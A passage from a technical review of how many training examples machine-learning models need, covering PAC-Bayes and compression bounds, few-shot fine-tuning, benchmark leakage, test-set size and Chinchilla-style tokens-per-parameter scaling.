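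Such compression is possible only because the file can omit most of the numbers in a network. A short random seed can reproduce the starting weights, and researchers can restrict training to a few random directions and store only the distance moved in each. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites a 2022 result that used compression to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

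### Adding noise to the weights

PAC-Bayes bounds reduce the number of bits further by allowing the weights to be imprecise. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a network that draws its weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far Q is from a distribution P chosen before seeing the data. If the network still works with a lot of noise in its weights, Q can be broad and the divergence small.

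Dziugaite and Roy used this method to get what were, to their knowledge, the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then adjusted the trained weights, and the noise on each one, to minimise the bound. They centred P on the random initial weights.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Upper limit on VC dimension | Test error with noise | PAC-Bayes bound |
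|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 26 million | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 26 million | 50.3% | Vacuous |

For the network in the first row, the KL divergence was about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 64 weights. It was 39 times as large when a network of the same design was trained on random labels, so this measure can differ between networks of the same design depending on what they have learned. It also grew slowly with network size, since five times as many weights raised the bound by only about six percentage points.

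The bound is still almost five times the measured error, and it applies to the noisy network rather than the original, which had a test error of 1.8%. Dziugaite and Roy also calculated limits on the error from the held-out images, and these were consistently around 3%.

### Bounds for language models

Researchers score a language model by its log loss on each next token, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above this is vacuous. A loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 20.

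In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) calculated the first useful bounds for large language models. The loss on a single token can be arbitrarily large, so they capped it by mixing a small, equal probability for every token into the model's predictions. Tokens in a text depend on each other, so they counted each document as one example. This left few examples relative to the size of the models, so they had to compress a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 severely.

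The compressed model had a guaranteed loss of at most 12.12 bits and a measured loss of 10.53, but it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same network without this compression had a measured loss of only 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, which is too loose to be useful.

Counting tokens instead of documents gives many more examples. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, did this with a version of the theory that allows each token to depend on the earlier ones. They could then use ordinary pretrained models and only had to round the weights. They rounded Meta's LLaMA 2 models to two bits per weight and evaluated them on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bounds were 4.28 bits for the model with 7 billion weights, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for guessing.

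These bounds cover a narrower kind of generalisation. They limit the average loss if we keep the texts in the dataset and redraw each next token, but not the loss on new texts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still a real test, because many different words could follow most passages. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound was about 98% correlated with accuracy on other tasks.

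Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The main quantity in their bound is

complexity = (weights ÷ tokens) × bits per weight × ln 2

The bound again depends on the ratio of weights to data, but multiplied by the number of bits each weight needs. At 20 tokens per weight and three bits per weight, there are about seven tokens per bit. In the worked example, the rounded model's expected loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. The training loss is about 2.9 bits, so the rounded model's expected loss is at most about 5.5 bits.

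The researchers tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, leaving out the largest because it did not round properly. The bound improved with size because larger models lost less accuracy from rounding and their loss varied less from token to token. The terms that depend only on the complexity, which make up most of the bound, stayed the same.

### Testing the measures against each other

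Even a loose bound could be useful if it was lower for networks that generalise better. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 image networks, systematically varying the training settings. Some measures looked promising, and others failed unexpectedly.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a harder test to 24 measures derived from that study. To pass, a measure had to move in the same direction as the generalisation gap when the experimenters changed a setting, in every environment rather than on average. Every measure had at least one environment in which it always moved in the wrong direction. Some were fairly reliable on a dataset of house-number photographs, but none was reliable on both that dataset and CIFAR-10.

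In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that small changes in training can have the same effect. They studied the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through a network and is unaffected by the doubling and halving described above. They trained a ResNet-50 image network on pictures of clothing, using three combinations of optimiser (the method for updating the weights) and step size. The test error hardly changed, but the path norm started near 100,000 with one optimiser and near 0.1 with another at the same step size. With smaller steps, the second optimiser also gave values above 100,000.

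A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though their test errors were very different. Zhang and Louis had more success with a measure based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data. It ranked the datasets correctly and followed the learning curves. But it can't reflect differences caused by the training method, and they approximated it with a model that doesn't learn its own features. The number of weights is stable under these changes only because it doesn't depend on them.

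### Where uniform convergence fails

The VC inequality and many other bounds use uniform convergence, meaning that they hold for every function in a class at once. Shrinking the class to the functions that training is likely to produce can tighten such a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), showed that even this may not be enough to explain why deep networks generalize.

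A simplified version of their argument uses a linear classifier. Each input has one useful feature, which is 0.07 for the positive class and −0.07 for the negative class. Each input also has 10,000 noise features, each random with mean zero and variance 1/10,000. We get the weights from 100 training examples by adding the positive inputs and subtracting the negative ones.

For a new example, the useful feature contributes 0.49 towards the correct answer, and the noise typically moves the total by about 0.1 in either direction. The classifier therefore makes less than one mistake in a million. We then reverse the sign of every noise feature in the training examples. This mirrored sample was as likely to occur as the original. The useful feature still contributes 0.49, but the noise now contributes about −1 because the weights were fitted to the original noise, so the classifier gets all 100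 mirrored examples wrong.

For every typical sample, the classifier trained on its mirror image therefore has an error of 100% on the sample and almost zero on new data. A guarantee that covers all the classifiers training might produce has to allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between the two errors, even though each classifier generalises almost perfectly.

In this example the error on the sample is too high. That is a problem for two-sided bounds such as the VC inequality, but it doesn't rule out a bound that limits only how far test error can rise above training error. Nagarajan and Kolter also reported that, in practice, some bounds for deep networks increased with the amount of training data, while the test error fell.

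### Whether established theory is enough

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the success of large networks never required a new theory of generalisation. The bound based on P(h) depends only on the function that training produced, so it doesn't penalise a class for also containing functions that fit noise. Large networks trained on real data tend to fit well and compress well. Random labels take many more bits to fit, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for them.

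Wilson illustrates this with polynomials. We can allow a very high degree and penalise the coefficients of higher powers more heavily, instead of limiting the degree. The fit then uses high powers only when the data require them. In Wilson's experiments, a polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty did at least as well as unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and 15, for every problem and sample size. Wilson calls this preference for simple functions, which doesn't exclude complex ones, a soft inductive bias.

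Zhang and Louis object to using the tightest compression bounds, including the 2022 result for CIFAR-10, to explain why networks generalise. They found that the compressed networks made many mistakes on their training data, and that this error made up most of the bound. As they added examples, this training error rose towards the test error, while the complexity term barely changed. They think such a bound may reveal more about the compression method than about why the original network, which has almost no training error, generalises.

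Wilson answers a similar criticism by saying that networks trained in a few random directions often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds for language models don't need this restriction. That answers part of the objection, but the compressed GPT-2 shows how much performance a model can lose in exchange for a guarantee.

Wilson also emphasises that the bounds can become tighter as models grow. The evidence for this is mixed. In the document-level study, going from 124 million to 849 million weights lowered the bound only from 12.12 to 12.01 bits. The token-level bounds for LLaMA 2 became looser with size. Finzi and colleagues found tighter bounds for larger models, but those models were also trained on more data.

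The theory also takes compressibility as given. Wilson suggests that simple solutions occupy a growing share of the possible weight settings as a network gets larger, and cites experiments in which drawing weights at random until they fitted the data gave results competitive with ordinary training. Wilson calls why larger networks favour compressible solutions a "fascinating open question". The bounds are good evidence that large networks can generalise without contradicting established theory, but weaker evidence that the theory explains how well they generalise.

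### Using the measures to plan a dataset

A researcher can measure the margin, the size of the weights or the size of the compressed file only after collecting the data and training a model. Bounds based on these measures can then certify the model, but a test set usually does this better. A bound calculated from the training data is more attractive when examples are so scarce that all of them are needed for training. However, these bounds are also most likely to be vacuous when the sample is small.

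A project could estimate how many examples it needs by compressing a model trained on a pilot sample and multiplying the compressed size in bits by 35. But a model trained on more data may store more information, so the requirement can change as the dataset grows. Finzi and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the information stored in the Pythia models from how their loss fell during training. When data and weights grew together, this limit rose roughly as the square root of the amount of data. If that pattern held elsewhere, four times as much data would roughly double the number of examples per bit. A project would still have to measure the pattern by training its own models on samples of several sizes, and those runs would also produce an ordinary learning curve, which forecasts test error directly.

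## Training a pretrained model further on few examples

The rules in earlier sections treat the training examples as a model's only source of information. Many developers now start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples.

Suppose we fine-tune a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 examples. We have one example for every 7 million weights, while the rule of ten examples per weight would require 70 billion examples. Developers often freeze the original weights and train a small added set instead. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, the thin matrices could be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, with 65,536 weights in total. Doing this for 64 matrices gives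 about 4.2 million trainable weights, or 4,200 per example instead of 7 million. The rule would still require about 42 million examples, 42,000 times as many as we have.

The bound based on P(h) in the previous section suggests why so few examples can be enough. The probabilities P(h) can depend on any data except the task's own examples, so they can reflect what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose pretraining leaves K equally plausible solutions, and fine-tuning only has to pick one. With ln(20K)/0.02 examples, test error exceeds training error by at most ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. A thousand candidates require about 500 examples and a million require about 840, whatever the size of the model. Nobody can list the candidates for a real model, so this calculation can't be used to set a sample size.

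### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers fine-tuning needs to adjust. They wrote the model's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Mz

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, z is a list of d numbers, and M is a fixed random matrix that spreads those numbers over all the weights. Training changes only z, which starts at zero. They defined the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from training every weight.

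The table shows the estimates for two tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Pretrained model | Intrinsic dimension, MRPC | Intrinsic dimension, QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
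| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so MRPC has one example for every 96,000 weights, but about 18 for every number in z, which would satisfy the rule of ten. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily during pretraining, although pretraining did not include those tasks. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, the opposite of what one would expect from counting weights.

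The 90% target is lenient, though. On a two-way task where full fine-tuning gets 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%, which is only about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. Finding d also takes many training runs on labelled examples, so d isn't known when someone is planning how many to collect.

The researchers derived a bound on the generalisation gap that grows with √(d/m) for m examples and doesn't depend on the total number of weights. If we store each number in z with 16 bits, the earlier formula for compressed models limits the gap for RoBERTa-Large to about 11 percentage points on QQP but 56 on MRPC, which is useless for a two-way task. The bound also applies only to models trained through z, and nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays within such a small space.

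### A handful of images per class

CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text, can classify a photograph without any task examples by comparing it with the names of the classes. Many researchers believed that training all of CLIP's weights on a few images would cause overfitting, so they trained small sets of added weights instead. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) tested this belief on 11 datasets with 1 to 16 images per class. Training every weight with plain gradient descent gave higher average accuracy than LoRA and four other methods that train few weights. This held at every number of images, but they used fixed settings for each method, and more tuning might change the comparison.

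Training every weight with the optimiser Adam often left CLIP far less accurate than before. Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of how large its gradients usually are. With only a few images, this estimate was too low, and Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as that of plain gradient descent on the three datasets examined. Shrinking Adam's steps so that the first one matched gradient descent's raised its average accuracy on six datasets from 14.5% to 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for plain gradient descent. The number of examples per weight was the same in all these runs, so it can't explain the difference.

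Training fewer weights doesn't guarantee better generalisation either. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on eight images per class for some types of aircraft, then tested it on both those types and new ones. LoRA got 48.1% on the trained types but 6.8% on the new ones. BitFit, which trains only the constants added inside the network, got 47.7% and 39.2%.

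Another approach is to keep the pretrained network fixed and fit a simple classifier to its outputs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a linear classifier on the outputs of a large vision model pretrained without labels. The reduced Inception network, trained only on CIFAR-10, got about 86%.

*Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier on frozen DINOv3 embeddings of eight labelled photographs per category. The classifier's F1 score for octopuses, which combines the share of octopuses it found with the share of its octopus labels that were right, was 0.762. A ConvNeXt network trained on the full labelled set scored 0.750.

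### A thousand instructions

After pretraining a language model on raw text, developers usually train it on instructions paired with good responses, so that it behaves like an assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only 1,000 such examples, selecting 750 from online forums and preparing 250 by hand. Their base model, Meta's LLaMA, had 65 billion weights, or 65 million per example. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens in total, so there were still about 87,000 weights per token.

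People compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and usually preferred LIMA's to that of a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test on a smaller LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many examples did not clearly improve response quality, as rated by ChatGPT. Filtering out poor examples raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

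Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, while later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. A further test on conversations supported this. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%.

Preference ratings are a weak test of a model's knowledge. LIMA also did worse on types of prompts that were rare in its training set. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples concerned harmful requests, and the model responded safely to six of ten malicious prompts.

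### One maths problem

Later work on reinforcement learning also raised the question of how much fine-tuning teaches a model. In this method, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Training on one problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

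One of the most effective training problems was about wind pressure on a sail. Before this training, the model could already do most of the steps and usually had trouble only with the last one, calculating the cube root of 2,048. The answer used for training was 12.8, although the correct value is about 12.7.

"One example" understates the resources involved. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times at each training step, or more than a million times over 1,000 steps. The researchers had also ranked the 1,209 candidate problems using a training run on all of them. This ranking seems to have mattered little, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried individually raised the score by at least 28 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer and the other was too difficult.

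Much of the gain came from presentation. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its responses.

| Treatment | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Sail problem and a solution included in the prompt, no training | 59.0% |
| Training on the sail problem, reward for a readable answer | 65.4% |
| Training on the sail problem, reward for a correct answer | 72.8% |
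| Training on 1,209 problems, reward for a correct answer | 73.6% |

Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, produced a gain about four fifths as large as training on the sail problem did. The gains were also much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One problem can match a large set partly because the large set adds little. Training on all 1,209 problems raised Llama's score from 40.8% to 43.2%, while training on the sail problem raised it to 45.8%.

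Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found more direct evidence that this training selects among existing solutions. They tested OLMo-2-1B on school maths problems during reinforcement learning on a full dataset. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Before training, it already solved 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 tries, though some of those successes may have been lucky. That figure rose to 96.9%, so training may also have enabled the model to solve a few new problems.

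*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems on which a model's reasoning barely improved, even after training on easier ones. By contrast, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Leaked test questions

A small training sample can look sufficient because the test problems were already in the model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems. Its pretraining text most likely included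 the full MATH500 problems.

Suppose 40% of a test's questions leaked into the pretraining data, and the model has memorized the answers but gives them in the wrong format. Training on a few examples fixes the format, so the model now gets all the leaked questions right. If it gets half of the others right, it scores 70%, although its accuracy on new questions is only 50%. A larger test set with the same share of leaked questions would measure this inflated score more precisely, but would not correct it.

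Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH500. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into its pretraining data. Rewarding correct answers on these problems steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with incorrect rewards also helped the newer Qwen3-8B, but not Llama or OLMo.

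Training on one problem may still have taught Wang and colleagues' model something, because the model also improved on tests with little sign of leakage. One was Minerva Math, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the truncated problems. Their smaller Qwen model's score on that test rose from 8.1% to 29.8% after training on the sail problem, and to 22.1% when only readable answers were rewarded. On the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the model's release, its score rose from 4.6% to 7.1%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30.

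### Small tables

TabPFN applies pretraining to tables of data, such as medical records. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues pretrained it on about 100 million synthetic tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). For each table, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, passed random numbers through it, and kept some of the results as columns. The model learned to predict hidden labels from the rest of the table. Using only synthetic tables kept real test data out of pretraining.

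A researcher gives TabPFN a whole labelled table along with new rows to predict. TabPFN predicts their labels in one pass without changing its weights, so the number of training rows per fitted weight doesn't apply.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. With both methods on default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on the classification datasets and CatBoost, a leading tree-based method, averaged 0.752, on a scale where the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. This scale can make small differences in accuracy look large. TabPFN also matched CatBoost's accuracy with half as many training rows, which is a more useful result for planning.

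The row limit has since grown from 1,000 in the 2023 version to 10,000 in the version in the 2025 paper and a million in TabPFN-3, released in 2026, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). But pretraining doesn't help on every table. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than the tree-based method XGBoost on data about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease, within the variation between runs. It scored lower on two intensive-care databases (0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792).

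### Where a few examples are not enough

Pretraining helps less when the task is far from the pretraining data. Warden warned that a network trained on ordinary photographs would need many more examples for X-rays or satellite pictures. *Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs* (2026) used DINOv3 to mark cracks in sound-based images of borehole walls. With 20 or more labelled images, DINOv3 outlined cracks more accurately than networks trained from scratch, and with 40 it beat the best of those networks even when they had 80. With only five or ten images, one of the networks trained from scratch did better. On the related task of picking out natural fractures, DINOv3 did better than those networks even with five images.

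More relevant pretraining can help as much as more labels. In *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025), a version of CLIP specialised for satellite images beat the original under all five fine-tuning methods. It also beat another specialised version that was about as accurate before fine-tuning, so a model's initial accuracy does not reliably predict how well it will adapt.

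New facts are different because they may follow no pattern. If a shop assigns arbitrary codes to 5,000 products, a model trained on 1,000 of the codes can't infer the other 4,000. Every code has to be in the training data or in a document supplied with the question. Devroye and Lugosi's lower bound, described earlier, is based on the same kind of problem.

A small sample may contain no examples of a rare class. If one case in 1,000 belongs to a class, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

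A model can fail on inputs that differ from its training examples when more than one solution fits those examples. Suppose all ten pictures of a disease come from one scanner and all ten healthy pictures from another. A model that recognises the scanner fits these examples as well as one that recognises the disease, but the first model will fail at a hospital with different equipment. Adding more pictures won't help if the diseased ones still all come from one scanner and the healthy ones from the other.

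### The size of the test set

Pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed for training but not the number needed to measure accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent test examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table uses p = 90%.

| Test examples | Standard error | Range covering about 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84% to 96% |
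| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 89.4% to 90.6% |

A project that fine-tunes a model on 100 examples may therefore need many more for testing. 100 test examples are too few to reliably distinguish a model with 88% accuracy from one with 92%. Testing both models on the same examples helps, because only the examples that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If there are 50 such examples in a test set of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 if each model is tested on its own 1,000 examples.

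Several results in this section have wide margins of error. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 comes from 300 prompts and has a standard error of about 2.9 points. At a score of 73%, MATH500's standard error is about 2 points, so the 0.8-point difference between training on the sail problem alone and training on all 1,209 problems could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also saved a version of the model every 20 steps, up to 100 versions in a full run, and reported the one with the best average test score. This choice favours versions that scored well by chance. Using a separate validation set to choose the version avoids this, but takes more labelled examples.

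Results for individual classes are reliable only if each class has enough test examples. In the underwater study, overall accuracy after training on all the labelled images was 91.8%, give or take about 1.4 points. But only ten of the test photographs showed octopuses, so missing one more would lower the share found by ten points. That sensitivity to a single photograph matters more than the 0.012 difference between the two octopus scores.

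## Training tokens per parameter in language models

A company about to train a language model usually knows how many chips it can use and for how long. With that computation, it can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the split that gives the lowest loss and arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter.

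Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total computation C for N parameters and D tokens is therefore about 6ND, so if C is fixed, a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as many tokens.

Earlier advice favoured large models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, recommended using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps taken in training. Developers normally reduce it gradually so that it is small by the end. The 2020 study used the same long schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through looked worse than it would have after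 a schedule of the right length. The study therefore underestimated how well training on smaller datasets could work. Most of its models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They first varied the amount of text for each model size and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of computation. They then fixed nine computation budgets and looked for the best model size within each. They found with both methods that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. The first method gives an optimum of 20.2 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion.

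To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The researchers also changed the optimiser and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the new ratio may not account for the whole gain.

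### From a loss formula to a ratio

The third method was to fit a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text exactly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text.

Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown. A larger N reduces the second term but increases the third, because there is less text. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two effects balance:

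αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with ND = C/6 gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C, and the best ratio of D to N is the same for every budget. If α is larger than β, the ratio rises with the budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. For Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, their unrounded estimates give 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. That is about three times the ratio from their other two methods.

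Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For Gopher's budget, this gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the total so small that the program stopped too early. The same fault made the confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. With the correction, all three methods support a ratio near 20.

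The table applies the corrected formula to Gopher's budget, with losses in nats per token. The last column gives the share of computation the best split would save while reaching the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total loss | Computation wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 12 trillion | 1,500 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 2.025 | 79% |
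| 35 billion | 2.7 trillion | 78 | 0.104 | 0.059 | 1.980 | 17% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 1.974 | 0% |
| 140 billion | 690 billion | 5 | 0.064 | 0.098 | 1.979 | 14% |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 1.2 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 | 47% |

The loss changes little near the best ratio. A developer who chose 5 or 78 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would waste only about a sixth of the computation.

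### Why 20 is not a minimum

GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. That is far below Widrow's ten examples per weight, and the older rules predict severe overfitting. But when a model trains on each token only once, it predicts each token before training on it, so its training loss is also a fair measure of its loss on new text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used training loss in place of test loss. A model trained this way has almost no generalisation gap, whatever its ratio of tokens to parameters. It also stays far from zero training error, where double descent peaks. By the corrected formula, the drawback of a low ratio is wasted computation.

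A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't guarantee a low loss either. The formula gives a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and 1.97 for one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At those losses, the typical probability the model gives the correct token is 8% and 14%, respectively.

For a developer with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation, the formula implies that the largest possible model is best, because increasing N always lowers the predicted loss if D stays the same. The older rules based on weights or VC dimension would call for a smaller model. However, all of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used less than one full pass through the data, so they don't show what happens when a large model is trained on the same text many times.

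### The ratios of real models

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
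| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

DeepSeek-V3 has two ratios because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. The computation depends on the active parameters, but all the parameters can store information. Counting all of them gives a ratio of 22, close to Chinchilla's, while counting only the active ones gives 400, which makes the model look heavily trained.

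By November 2026, ratios far above 20 tokens per parameter were normal. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected published parameter and training-token counts for 257 models. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below a billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, it was 1,640 per active parameter. Most of the strongest closed models are missing from these medians because their developers usually keep at least one of the two counts secret.

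The ratio falls as models get larger, partly because developers often train several models on much the same text. Meta also used about 15 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, or roughly 210 per parameter.

### Why developers go past 20

Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the loss for a given amount of training compute, but running the finished model also takes compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model uses less compute every time someone uses it.

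By the corrected formula, a model half the size of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table of losses can match its loss if it is trained on 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, or about 100 per parameter. Training the smaller model takes 29% more computation, but it then uses 70 billion fewer operations for each token it generates. These savings equal the extra training computation after about 2.4 trillion generated tokens, a total that a widely used model can easily pass.

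A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters cannot reach the target loss with any amount of text, because the loss from its size alone is more than the target allows.

Reinforcement learning increases the number of generated tokens because the model writes many attempts at each problem during training. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio because of the cost of generating text for reinforcement learning and for users. One hundred times the ratio would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

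Very long pretraining may make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After the same kind of instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to parameters becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues, so that fine-tuning damages more of what the model has already learned. The result means that a lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a better finished model. But the effect was small in this comparison and appeared at more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, so a developer choosing between 20 and 200 has little reason to worry about it.

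### Reading the same text again

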